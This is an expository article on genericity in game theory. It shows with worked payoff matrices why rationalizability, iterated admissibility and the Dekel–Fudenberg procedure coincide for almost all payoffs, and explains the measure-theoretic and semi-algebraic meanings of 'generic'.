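# Genericity in game theory: when different elimination procedures give the same prediction for almost all payoffs

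## The procedures being compared

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Much of it is about predicting which strategies sensible players might choose in a given game. Many of the proposed procedures work by elimination. They start from everything a player could do, remove the choices that fail some test of good sense, and repeat the test on what remains. Different tests can lead to different predictions, but game theorists often say that two such procedures agree "for generic games", which means, roughly, whenever the payoffs avoid certain exact coincidences. Rationalizability, iterated admissibility and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure are three of these procedures simple enough to run by hand.

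### Payoffs, beliefs and best replies

A payoff matrix, also called the strategic form of a game, gives every player's payoff for each combination of strategies. With two players, it is a table in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, neither seeing the other's choice. The cell where they meet lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's. Payoffs measure how much each player likes the result, on a scale that lets the player compare gambles by their average payoff, so a fair coin toss between 4 and 1 is worth 2.5.

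Player 1 has to choose without knowing the column. Game theorists describe that uncertainty with a belief, which is a probability for each of the opponent's strategies, and they call a strategy a best reply to a belief if no other strategy has a higher average payoff under it. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, a set of lecture slides from Bocconi University, works through a case with five rows and two columns. Only player 1's payoffs matter for it, and the last column gives their average when ℓ and r are equally likely:

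| | ℓ | r | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **b** | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **e** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that player 1 assigns to r. The expected payoff is 4 − 3q from a and 1 + 3q from b, while c always gives 2. The best reply is a when q < 1/2 and b when q > 1/2, and the two tie at 2.5 when q = 1/2. So c is never a best reply, even though it guarantees 2, more than any other single row does.

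### Strict and weak dominance

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some random mixture of strategies, gives a higher payoff against everything the opponents can do. Row c strictly dominates row f. No single row dominates c, since a does worse against r and b does worse against ℓ, but a coin toss between a and b gives an expected payoff of 2.5 in both columns and so dominates c. Any mixture of a and b that puts a weight strictly between one third and two thirds on a also dominates c. This makes c a bad choice even for a player who never randomizes, because under any belief the better of a and b has an expected payoff at least as high as their average, and so higher than c's.

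Weak dominance is a weaker condition than strict dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated, or inadmissible, if some other strategy or mixture never does worse and does better against at least one combination of the opponents' strategies. Row a weakly dominates row e because both give 4 against ℓ, while against r, a gives 1 and e gives 0.

The definitions of dominance do not mention beliefs at all. Two facts connect them to best replies, and game theorists usually credit both to the economist David Pearce, who published them in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984):

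- A strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to at least one belief.
- A strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to at least one full-support belief, meaning a belief that gives every strategy of the opponents some positive probability.

Row e is a best reply only when the row player is certain of ℓ, and then it ties with a. If r has any positive probability, a is strictly better than e.

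A strategy that gives a lower payoff than some mixture in every column also gives a lower payoff under every belief, which proves one direction of the first fact. For the other direction, fix a strategy s and imagine a contest. One side picks a mixture and collects the amount by which it beats s on average. The other side picks the belief to make that amount as small as possible. The first side can secure zero by picking s. By John von Neumann's maxmin theorem, the final amount is the same whichever side commits first. If the amount is positive, a single mixture beats s under every belief, so s is strictly dominated. If the amount is zero, there is a single belief under which no mixture beats s, so s is a best reply to it. For row c in the table, the amount is 0.5.

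The easier direction of the second fact has a similar proof. If a mixture never does worse than s and sometimes does better, then it has a higher expected payoff than s under any belief that gives every column some weight. The converse is harder to prove and relies on the matrix being finite. Mixing finitely many strategies gives a set of payoffs with corners and flat faces. If this set could be round, a strategy might not be weakly dominated and still be a best reply only to beliefs that give some column no weight.

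Neither fact was wholly new in 1984. Battigalli notes that the statistician Abraham Wald had a theorem related to Pearce's version of the first in the 1940s. *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) cites van Damme, and Gale and Sherman, alongside Pearce for the second. Zimper (2005) later extended the first fact from finite to compact strategy sets in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*.

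With three or more players, the facts require that a player's beliefs be allowed to treat the opponents' choices as correlated. Such beliefs can be reasonable even if the opponents choose separately, and Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) give a good argument for this in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. Suppose player 3 does not know how people generally play a certain game. Seeing what player 1 does would then teach player 3 something about what player 2 is likely to do, even if players 1 and 2 have never met.

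### Three ways to eliminate

Pearce and Bernheim arrived at rationalizability independently in 1984, and it runs as follows.

1. For each player, delete every strategy that is a best reply to no belief. By Pearce's first fact these are the strictly dominated strategies, so a check for dominance does the job.
2. In the smaller matrix, let beliefs give probability only to strategies that are still there, and delete again.
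3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

The original papers on rationalizability required independent beliefs about separate opponents. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) point out in *Admissibility in Games* that this version can leave fewer strategies than repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones, whereas later definitions allow correlation and make the two identical. The order of deletion makes no difference, because a strictly dominated strategy remains strictly dominated after other deletions. Battigalli (2026) uses this order independence in *Iterated Dominance and Rationalizability* to turn the procedure into a practical method of calculation.

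Weakly dominated strategies are not so well behaved. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh contain this small matrix (the labels are added):

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **M** | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 6, 4 | 4, 4 |

Row B weakly dominates both T and M. If we delete T first, R weakly dominates L for player 2. With L gone, B beats M, so the prediction is (B, R), where each player gets 4. If we delete M first, L weakly dominates R instead, and the same steps lead to (B, L), where player 1 gets 6.

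Iterated admissibility avoids the problem by fixing the order of deletion. Each round deletes all players' weakly dominated strategies at once, with dominance determined by the matrix left from the previous round. The procedure stops when no strategy is weakly dominated. In the Edinburgh matrix, T and M are deleted in the same round, which leaves player 2 indifferent between L and R. The procedure therefore stops with B for player 1 and both L and R for player 2.

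The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure deletes every weakly dominated strategy of every player in the first round and only strictly dominated strategies in later rounds.

### One matrix, three answers

The following matrix comes from Asheim and Dufwenberg (1996), in *Admissibility and Common Knowledge*:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Rationalizability deletes nothing, because every strategy is a best reply to some belief. For player 1, U and D are both best replies to L, and M is the best reply to R. For player 2, L is the best reply to M, and R is the best reply to D.

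The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure removes D in the first round, because U does as well as D against L and better against R. This leaves U and M against L and R. Player 2 now gets 1 from L in both rows, but R gives 1 against U and 0 against M. L therefore weakly dominates R, but not strictly. The procedure stops here because after the first round it removes only strictly dominated strategies.

Iterated admissibility also deletes D first. It still applies weak dominance in the second round, so it then deletes R. Against L alone, U gives a payoff of 1 and M gives 0, so the procedure deletes M in the third round, and the prediction is (U, L).

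| Procedure | Player 1 may play | Player 2 may play |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | U, M, D | L, R |
| Dekel–Fudenberg | U, M | L, R |
| Iterated admissibility | U | L |

### Rationality, and rationality plus caution

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, derives rationalizability from two premises. The first is that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and choose a best reply to some belief about them. The second is that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The premises allow a player to be completely certain of an opponent's choice. In the matrix above, player 2 can justify R by expecting D. Player 1 would play D if certain of L, player 2 would play L expecting M, and player 1 would play M expecting R. These beliefs form a loop, so R, D, L and M are all rationalizable. Yet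 player 1 gains nothing by choosing D over U, and does worse if player 2 does not play L.

The other two procedures also require players to be cautious. Asheim and Perea (2019), in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*, call a player cautious if they take into account all of the opponents' strategies, including very unlikely ones. By Pearce's second fact, a best reply to a full-support belief is never weakly dominated.

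So far so good, but caution is hard to combine with the thought that the opponent is rational too. If player 2 is cautious, D must get some probability. If player 2 also thinks that player 1 is rational and cautious, D should get none. Brandenburger and colleagues, who trace the difficulty to work by Larry Samuelson in 1992, resolve it by letting a player hold several hypotheses in order of priority. The first hypothesis settles the choice unless it leaves a tie, in which case the player turns to the second, and so on down the list. A strategy that appears only lower down is infinitely less likely than one at the top, but the player has not ruled it out. (Another procedure, comprehensive rationalizability, demotes strategies instead of deleting them.)

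Asheim and Dufwenberg set out two results from the early 1990s, by Adam Brandenburger and by Dale Stahl, that express the difference between the two cautious procedures in terms of these ranked hypotheses. Under the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, a player must regard each deleted strategy as infinitely less likely than *some* surviving strategy. Under iterated admissibility, the player must regard it as infinitely less likely than *every* surviving strategy. In the earlier example, once D has been deleted, the weaker condition allows player 2 to rank U first, D second and M last. U leaves L and R tied, and D breaks the tie in favour of R. Under the stronger condition, both U and M must come before D, so M breaks the tie in favour of L.

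Asheim and Dufwenberg doubt that the stronger condition is reasonable for this matrix, because it makes player 2 treat D as less plausible than M merely because D was eliminated first, even though iterated admissibility eventually eliminates M too. Hillas and Kohlberg make the same objection to iterated weak dominance in general. But the objection does not apply to every game. If player 2's payoffs stay the same but U and M each give player 1 exactly 1 in both columns while D gives 0, player 1 has equally good reason to play U or M and no reason ever to play D. It then seems natural for player 2 to treat both as more plausible than D and choose L, as iterated admissibility predicts but the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure does not.

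Dekel and Fudenberg had a different reason for stopping weak elimination after one round. Players know their own payoffs, so each can discard their own weakly dominated strategies. To go further, they have to be sure what the others will discard, which requires being sure of the others' payoffs. Suppose player 2 gives a small probability to player 1 being indifferent among all three rows and choosing D, and otherwise expects U. Then R gives a payoff of 1 in either case, while L gives 0 against D, so R is better. A small doubt of this kind can overturn a weak dominance relation but not a strict one. Dekel and Fudenberg proved that the strategies that can survive iterated admissibility in games with vanishingly small doubts are exactly those that survive one round of weak elimination followed by rounds of strict elimination. Later work restated the assumption in terms of beliefs. In the handbook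 chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* (2015), Dekel and Siniscalchi describe it as "almost common belief" that players are rational and hold full-support beliefs.

### What the disagreement hangs on

In Asheim and Dufwenberg's first matrix, each difference between procedures depends on one exact equality between payoffs. Rationalizability and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure differ because U and D both give player 1 a payoff of 1 when player 2 plays L. If D's payoff there were 1.01, D would not be even weakly dominated, and all three procedures would keep every strategy. If it were 0.99, U would strictly dominate D, so rationalizability would also delete D and give the same answer as Dekel–Fudenberg.

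The gap between the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure and iterated admissibility depends on player 2 getting 1 from both L and R when player 1 plays U. If D's payoff is returned to its original 1 and R's payoff against U is changed instead, the gap closes. At 1.01, R is not dominated after D is eliminated, and both procedures stop with U, M, L and R. At 0.99, L strictly dominates R, and both procedures continue until only (U, L) remains. For each gap, changing one of the matrix's twelve payoffs by 0.01 in either direction is enough to close it.

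## What "for generic games" means

When game theorists write that two procedures agree "for generic games", they mean that matrices like Asheim and Dufwenberg's are exceptional among all matrices of that size. They make "exceptional" precise by treating each game as a point in a space and asking how much of that space the exceptions take up.

### A game as a point

Here is a two-by-two matrix with letters in place of numbers:

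| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | a, e | b, f |
| **D** | c, g | d, h |

Player 1's payoffs are a, b, c and d, and player 2's are e, f, g and h. These eight numbers determine the game, so we can treat it as a point in eight-dimensional space. Changing only a moves the point along one axis. Two games are close together if each payoff in one is close to the matching payoff in the other. A game with three rows and two columns has twelve payoffs, so it is a point in twelve-dimensional space.

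A tie is an equality between two payoffs of the same player. An equality between one player's payoff and the other's has no meaning, because each player's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. In a two-by-two game, each player has four payoffs, which make six pairs, so there are twelve possible ties. Only four of them affect a choice. Player 1 compares a with c if player 2 plays L, and b with d if player 2 plays R. Player 2 compares e with f, and g with h. A tie such as a = b means only that player 1, after choosing U, doesn't care what player 2 does.

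Thirty ties are possible in Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix, and nine of them would affect a choice. Two of those nine occur, and they account for the two differences between the procedures.

### Why ties have measure zero

Suppose first that only two payoffs vary, a and c, each between 0 and 1. The possible games fill a square, and the games with a = c lie on its diagonal. We can cover the diagonal with 1,000 small squares of side 0.001, whose total area is 0.001. With a million squares of side 0.000001, the total area is 0.000001, and we can make it as small as we like by using smaller squares. A set is called a null set, or a set of measure zero, if we can cover it with boxes whose total volume is as small as we like.

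The same holds in all eight dimensions. If we fix every payoff except a, the tie a = c occurs at exactly one value of a. Each slice of the tie set along the a-axis is therefore a single point, which has length zero. By Fubini's theorem, we can find the volume of a set by integrating the lengths of its slices along one axis, so the tie set has volume zero.

The games with at least one tie also form a null set. For any positive number, such as 0.0001, we can cover each of the twelve tie sets with boxes whose total volume is less than a twelfth of that number. All the boxes together then have a total volume below the number. The same argument shows that the union of any finite collection of null sets is null. The union of an infinite collection is also null if we can number its sets 1, 2, 3 and so on.

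A null set has zero volume, but it can be large in other ways. The games with a = c, for example, form a seven-dimensional hyperplane that runs through the whole space and contains infinitely many games.

Measure zero also implies probability zero when someone draws the payoffs at random from a distribution with a density. The probability of any region is then the integral of the density over that region. This integral is zero over a null set, so the probability of drawing a tie is zero. The payoffs don't have to be independent or uniformly distributed, but the argument requires a density, which a distribution over payoffs in whole cents doesn't have.

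### The parts of a genericity claim

"Generic" is often all that a paper prints of a longer statement. Blume and Zame (1994), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove a theorem that makes a good model because they spell everything out. It concerns two refinements of Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies where each is a best reply to the others. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, keeps only those combinations that are limits of equilibria in which players make every possible mistake with some small probability. Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, introduced, requires every decision to be optimal for the rest of the game, given a belief about how play has gone so far. The theorem has four parts:

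1. **What stays fixed.** The game tree, including who moves when and what each mover knows. Blume and Zame also fix the probabilities of any chance moves.
2. **What varies.** Every player's payoff at every end point. With two players and five end points, that is ten numbers.
3. **What holds.** The perfect and the sequential equilibrium strategies are the same.
4. **Where it may fail.** A closed set of payoffs with fewer dimensions than the whole payoff space. Each tree has its own exceptional set.

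*The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium: an extension* (Luo, Qian and Sun, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which only one payoff, u, varies. Player 1 either stops the game or chooses L or R. If the game continues, player 2 chooses l or r without seeing whether player 1 chose L or R. Player 2 does better with l after L, and does better with r after R exactly when u is above 1.

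Suppose player 1 stops and player 2 would have played r. If u is below 1, l is better for player 2 whatever player 1 did, so both refinements rule out this combination. If u is above 1, both allow it. At u = 1, l and r tie if player 2 is certain that R has occurred, so the combination is a sequential equilibrium. It is not a perfect equilibrium, because l is strictly better if L has any chance at all. The two refinements therefore differ only at u = 1, a single point on the line of possible values of u.

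In the same game, Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes far less often than less serious ones, differs from perfect equilibrium at every u above 1. R is a worse mistake than L for player 1, so player 2 can't treat R as the more likely one and no longer has a reason to play r. Small changes in payoffs don't remove this disagreement, so we can't call it non-generic.

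The second part of the claim, the list of numbers that vary, matters because a statement could hold for almost all two-by-two games and fail for every zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's. For the two-by-two matrix, this condition imposes four equations, so the zero-sum games form a four-dimensional null set in the eight-dimensional space. A claim about almost all zero-sum games therefore has to be made separately, with only a, b, c and d varying.

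The phrase "a generic game" can also mislead, since any single game is one point in the space of payoffs and therefore a null set. Calling a particular game generic makes sense only relative to some list of exceptions. In work on games where every player sees every move, the exceptions are usually games with ties, so "generic" means that no player has the same payoff at two different end points.

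### Four definitions that can come apart

Measure zero isn't the only way to define a negligible set of exceptions. Luo and colleagues use dimension, and they note several alternatives in the literature. Four definitions cover the main ideas:

| Meaning of "generic" | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Almost everywhere | The exceptions form a null set |
| Full dimension | The exceptions have fewer dimensions than the payoff space |
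| Open and dense | The claim holds on an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every game |
| Residual | The claim holds on all points common to some sequence of open and dense sets |

A set is open if each of its points has some room around it that also belongs to the set. Openness matters to an economist who has measured payoffs only roughly. If agreement holds on an open set and the true game is in it, a sufficiently small measuring error does no harm. Density guarantees only that there is a well-behaved game near any given one, and it implies nothing about how many there are. (Researchers who vary players' beliefs instead of payoffs often use open and dense sets, because the space of beliefs about beliefs has no natural notion of volume.)

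An example on the line between 0 and 1 shows that these definitions differ. Suppose we list all the fractions in that interval (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on). We put an open interval of length 0.005 around the first fraction and one of length 0.0025 around the second, and we keep halving the length for each later fraction. Although the list is infinite, the intervals' total length is at most 0.01. We call the set they cover G.

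G is open because it is a union of open intervals, and it is dense because there are fractions as close as we like to any number. But a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of being in G. A claim that held only on G would therefore be generic in the "open and dense" sense but false for at least 99% of payoffs.

The fractions themselves show the opposite. They form a null set, because we could have made the intervals around them as short as we liked, but every stretch of the line contains some of them. If two procedures disagreed exactly when a certain payoff was a fraction, they would agree for almost all values of that payoff, but they would disagree at values arbitrarily close to any given one. A low dimension doesn't rule this out, since the fractions have dimension zero by the usual definitions, but the points they come arbitrarily close to fill the whole line.

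Of these definitions, the residual one conflicts most sharply with the measure-zero one. If we build versions of G with total lengths 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001 and so on, the set of numbers that lie in every version is residual by definition, but its length is zero. A claim that held for exactly these numbers would be generically true under the residual definition and generically false under the measure-zero definition.

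### Why the definitions agree for finite games

The elimination procedures proposed so far add, multiply and compare payoffs finitely many times, which restricts the shape that a set of exceptions can have. None of them checks whether a payoff is a rational number.

Rows a and b of the Battigalli example show how. They give player 1 (4, 1) and (1, 4) against the two columns ℓ and r. Let a third row, c, give x against ℓ and y against r, and leave out the other rows. A mixture that puts weight p on row a gives 1 + 3p against ℓ and 4 − 3p against r, so c is strictly dominated if some p between 0 and 1 satisfies

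1 + 3p > x and 4 − 3p > y.

Solving each inequality for p gives (x − 1)/3 < p < (4 − y)/3. Such a p exists between 0 and 1 exactly when x < 4, y < 4 and x + y < 5, and these three conditions involve only payoffs. The same calculation for weak dominance gives the same region plus two half-lines on its edge, x = 4 with y < 1 and y = 4 with x < 1. Row e of the original example, with payoffs (4, 0), lies on the first. In the plane of all pairs (x, y), the two kinds of dominance differ only on these half-lines, which have no area.

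The border x + y = 5 marks a coincidence of another kind. A row with payoffs (2.5, 2.5) has no tie with a or b in either column, but it matches their even mixture exactly, and it is a best reply only when player 1 considers ℓ and r equally likely. So a search for ties alone would miss some of the equalities that matter. If the payoffs of rows a and b vary as well, say (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the condition for c to lie on the line through them is

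(a₁ − x)(b₂ − y) = (b₁ − x)(a₂ − y),

a polynomial equation, with products of payoffs in it. Such equations also define null sets, unless they hold for all payoffs whatever, and the proof is the one for ties with an extra step. Fix every number but one. What remains is a polynomial in one variable, which has finitely many roots unless all its coefficients are zero. The coefficients are polynomials in the fixed numbers, of which there is one fewer, so by the same reasoning they all vanish together only on a null set. Everywhere else the slice is a finite set of points with length zero, and Fubini's theorem does the rest.

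A set is semi-algebraic if it is a finite union of pieces, each defined by finitely many polynomial equations and strict inequalities. A disc is semi-algebraic, and so is the region of dominated rows above. On a line, the only semi-algebraic sets are finite unions of points and intervals, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots and can change sign only at them. The set of all fractions is not semi-algebraic, and neither is G, which has infinitely many gaps.

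The definition of dominance includes the words "there is a mixture such that", so it isn't yet in this form. In the example we removed p by hand. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, from the early 1950s, guarantees that this kind of phrase can always be removed. Any finite statement made from real numbers, the four operations of arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "there is a number" and "for every number" is equivalent to one that doesn't use the last two phrases. A familiar example from school algebra is that there is a number x with x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0.

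An elimination procedure on a finite matrix can run in only finitely many ways, since there are finitely many strategies to delete. Each run corresponds to a finite list of statements about which strategies are dominated at each round. So the payoffs for which a procedure gives a particular answer form a semi-algebraic set, and so do the payoffs for which two procedures give different answers. Blume and Zame use the theorem this way for perfect and sequential equilibrium, but they don't need it for Nash equilibrium because they can write down the polynomial inequalities directly.

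Every semi-algebraic set is a finite union of smooth pieces, and its dimension is that of the largest piece. If the set has fewer dimensions than the space, it is null. Its closure, which adds the points on its edge, has the same dimension, whereas the closure of the rational numbers is the whole real line. The games outside the closure therefore form an open and dense set, which is also residual. If the set has as many dimensions as the space, it contains a solid ball. The ball has positive volume and contains no games from outside the set, so the set fails all four tests for being negligible. For a finite game, proving genericity in one of the four senses therefore proves it in all of them.

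None of this shows that the set where two particular procedures disagree is small. The half-line u > 1, where perfect and proper equilibrium differ, is semi-algebraic, and so is the single point u = 1. Each pair of procedures therefore needs its own proof.

### From counting equilibria to comparing procedures

Genericity entered game theory through the question of how many Nash equilibria a game has. A game can have infinitely many: if every payoff is zero, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller proved independently in 1971 that almost every payoff matrix of a given size has only finitely many equilibria, and John Harsanyi returned to the point in 1973.

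Game trees complicate this because a player may have many equally good plans for a position that nobody ever reaches, and small payoff changes don't remove them. Kreps and Wilson therefore counted equilibrium outcomes, meaning probability distributions over the end points, and proved that there are finitely many for almost all payoffs. This theorem too depends on letting every end point have its own payoffs. Srihari Govindan and Andrew McLennan showed in 2001 that if several end points lead to the same result, and so must carry the same payoffs, there can be infinitely many equilibrium distributions over results for an open set of payoffs.

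In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens used semi-algebraic sets to prove that the Nash equilibria of any finite game, generic or not, fall into finitely many connected pieces. Almost all trees have only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, and the outcome can't jump from one to another within a connected piece, so in these trees all the equilibria in a piece have the same outcome. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) still uses this step to show that each of its solutions has a single outcome.

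Kreps and Wilson also showed that for almost all payoffs, every sequential equilibrium outcome is a perfect equilibrium outcome, and almost all sequential equilibrium strategies are perfect. Blume and Zame strengthened the second result from almost all strategies to all of them. Perfect equilibria are limits of equilibria in which players make mistakes, where the mistakes shrink to zero and the payoffs stay fixed. Sequential equilibria are limits of the same kind, except that the payoffs may also vary along the sequence as long as they converge to the original ones. In the game with u = 1, suppose player 1 intends to stop but plays R by mistake with probability ε and L with probability ε². Then r is slightly worse than l at u = 1 but optimal at u = 1 + 2ε, which converges to 1 as ε shrinks to zero. Blume and Zame used the semi-algebraic structure to show that letting the payoffs vary adds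 no equilibria outside a closed, lower-dimensional set of payoffs.

Generic equivalence results can be combined because the union of two null sets is null. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, proved that sequential equilibrium generically coincides with quasi-perfect equilibrium, another refinement based on mistakes. With Blume and Zame's theorem, this implies that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium all coincide for almost all payoffs.

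Elimination procedures were in use long before anyone made such claims about them. *Comprehensive Rationalizability* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2019) traces the earliest applications of iterated admissibility to Robin Farquharson in 1969, Steven Brams in 1975 and Hervé Moulin in 1979. In 2004 Makoto Shimoji compared iterated admissibility with Pearce's extensive-form rationalizability, in which players explain observed moves as rational for as long as they can. Shimoji found that the two lead to the same outcome in many games played over time when the payoffs at the end points are generic.

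Luo and colleagues extended Blume and Zame's method to procedures of this sort. In 1999, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine wrote that they expected two non-equilibrium concepts, one based on Selten's idea and the other on Kreps and Wilson's, to differ only in non-generic games, but they left out the proof, which Luo and colleagues supplied. Luo and colleagues showed that the set of combinations of one player's payoffs, cautious belief and optimal strategy is semi-algebraic, so they didn't have to analyse each solution concept separately. One corollary is that, for payoff matrices outside a closed set of lower dimension, any sequence of deletions of weakly dominated strategies deletes only strictly dominated ones, and the order of deletion doesn't affect the result. The order does matter in the Edinburgh matrix, so that matrix must lie in the exceptional set.

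## Simultaneous moves: weak and strict dominance agree for almost all matrices

Luo and colleagues derived their result about weak dominance from the general theory of semi-algebraic sets. For payoff matrices, a more elementary proof assigns one number to each strategy and uses its sign. It shows that for matrices of any given size, rationalizability, the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure and iterated admissibility delete exactly the same strategies in every round, except on a closed null set of payoffs.

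### The best guarantee against a strategy

Take one strategy s of player 1, and let m be any mixture of player 1's other strategies. In each column, the advantage of m is its expected payoff minus the payoff of s. The smallest of these advantages is what m guarantees over s. Let v be the largest guarantee that any mixture offers:

v = max over mixtures m, min over columns c, of [u(m, c) − u(s, c)],

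where u is player 1's payoff. This is almost the contest from the proof of Pearce's first fact. In that contest, the side choosing the mixture could fall back on s itself and so never ended up below zero. Here s is not available, so v can be negative. For the five rows of the Battigalli example, the numbers are:

| | ℓ | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 1 | −3/7 |
| **b** | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
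| **e** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If v is positive, some mixture does better than s in every column, so s is strictly dominated. This is the case for c and f.

If v is negative, von Neumann's maxmin theorem gives a belief under which every other strategy has an expected payoff at least |v| below that of s. The belief may put no probability on some columns, but we can move a little probability to them and s will still be the only best reply. Since s is then a best reply to a full-support belief, it is not even weakly dominated, by Pearce's second fact. For row a, the belief puts probability 4/7 on ℓ. Row a then has an expected payoff of 19/7, while b and e have 16/7 each and the others less.

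If v is zero, some mixture does at least as well as s in every column, but none does better in all of them. Such a strategy may or may not be weakly dominated. Row e has v = 0 and is weakly dominated. A row with payoffs (2.5, 2.5), which matches the even mixture of a and b, would also have v = 0, but nothing would weakly dominate it.

What matters for the theorem is that weak dominance without strict dominance can happen only at v = 0. (A dominating mixture might put some weight on s itself, but then we can drop s and rescale the other weights, and the mixture still dominates.)

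### Why v is almost never zero

Suppose player 1 receives an extra amount t for choosing s, whatever the opponents do. Every mixture's advantage over s then falls by t in every column, so v also falls by t. A subsidy of 0.5 for row c changes its payoffs to (2.5, 2.5) and makes v zero. With a smaller subsidy, c is still strictly dominated, and with a larger one, it is the only best reply to some belief. In general, v is the subsidy at which s switches between these two cases, with a negative v meaning a tax.

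So v is zero at exactly one point on each line of matrices that differ only in this subsidy. To apply Fubini's theorem, we describe s by its payoff in the first column and the differences between its other payoffs and that one. This change of coordinates preserves volume. Varying only the first payoff of s in these coordinates moves us along one of the lines, so each slice of the set where v = 0 is a single point, and the set is null.

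The set is also closed. Changing each payoff by at most δ changes each advantage, and v, by at most 2δ. Row c's v of 0.5 therefore stays positive as long as every payoff is wrong by less than 0.25. John Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* (1973) defines "almost all games" to include this kind of robustness, by requiring the exceptions for each size of game to form a closed null set.

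### From one round to all of them

The number v belongs to a strategy in a particular matrix, and it can change when other strategies disappear. Asheim and Perea have an example about two firms, an entrant (rows) and an incumbent (columns), that each choose a good to produce. It may be the incumbent's established good, a similar one, or one that complements the established good. The entrant earns revenue of 3 if the firms choose different goods and 2 if they choose the same one, and every good costs it 2 to produce. The profits are:

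| | Established | Similar | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Similar** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Complement** | 1, 6 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

For the incumbent, the established good strictly dominates the similar one. For the entrant, v is −0.5 for each of the three goods, so no good is close to being dominated. But once the incumbent's similar good is deleted, v rises to 0 for the entrant's established good and its complement, because the similar good now gives the entrant 1 in both remaining columns. Rationalizability and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stop here. Iterated admissibility deletes both of those goods and ends with the entrant producing the similar good and the incumbent the established one.

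A small change in the entrant's cost for the similar good removes the disagreement. At a cost of 1.99, the similar good strictly dominates the other two in the second round, and all three procedures reach the same single prediction. At 2.01, it does not even weakly dominate them, and all three procedures stop after the first round.

To rule out every such coincidence, we require v to be nonzero in every possible reduced matrix, because which ones arise depends on the payoffs. In a three-by-three matrix, there are nine ways to pick two or three rows and single out one to test, and seven nonempty sets of columns to test it against. That makes 63 values of v for player 1 and 126 for both players. Each is zero only on a closed null set, by the same slicing argument as before, since v doesn't depend on payoffs outside the reduced matrix. The union of these finitely many sets is also closed and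 null. The same holds for larger matrices, which have more values of v but still finitely many.

For any matrix outside this union, the weakly dominated strategies in the first round are exactly the strictly dominated ones, so all three procedures delete the same strategies and reach the same smaller matrix. The same is true in each later round, until no strategy can be deleted.

For almost all matrices, the order of deleting weakly dominated strategies doesn't matter either. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, by Krzysztof Apt, points out that a weakly dominated strategy can stop being dominated after other deletions, because they may remove the only column in which the dominating strategy was better. This can't happen outside the exceptional set, where every weakly dominated strategy is also strictly dominated.

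### Three players and correlated beliefs

With three or more players, each column in the definition of v is a combination of the opponents' strategies, so the belief obtained from the maxmin theorem may be correlated across opponents. The result therefore concerns the version of rationalizability that allows correlation. The original version, which requires independent beliefs, can give a different answer on a whole region of payoffs.

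Suppose player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 has four strategies with these payoffs:

| | Up, Left | Up, Right | Down, Left | Down, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **D** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If player 3 thinks the outcome will be (Up, Left) or (Down, Right) with equal probability, B gives 4.1, A and C give 4, and D gives 3. So B is the only best reply, and its v is −0.1.

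With independent beliefs, the less likely of those two outcomes has a probability of at most 1/4. For B to do as well as both A and C, the two probabilities must be nearly equal, so their sum is not much above 1/2. The expected payoff of B is then at most about 2.1, and D is better. B is therefore never a best reply to an independent belief. All these comparisons hold by some margin, so B's status also differs between the two versions for every nearby matrix, and restricting attention to generic payoffs does not remove the difference.

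### A coincidence without a tie

The procedures can also disagree in a matrix with no ties. Here is one:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 6 | 0, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **y** | 0, 3 | 3, 7 | 6, 0 |
| **z** | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 4, 8 |

Player 1 never gets the same payoff from two rows in the same column, and player 2 never gets the same payoff from two columns in the same row. Yet the mixture with weight 1/3 on x and 2/3 on y weakly dominates z. It gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 against L, 2 against C and 17/3 against R, which is the same as z's payoff against L and C and higher against R.

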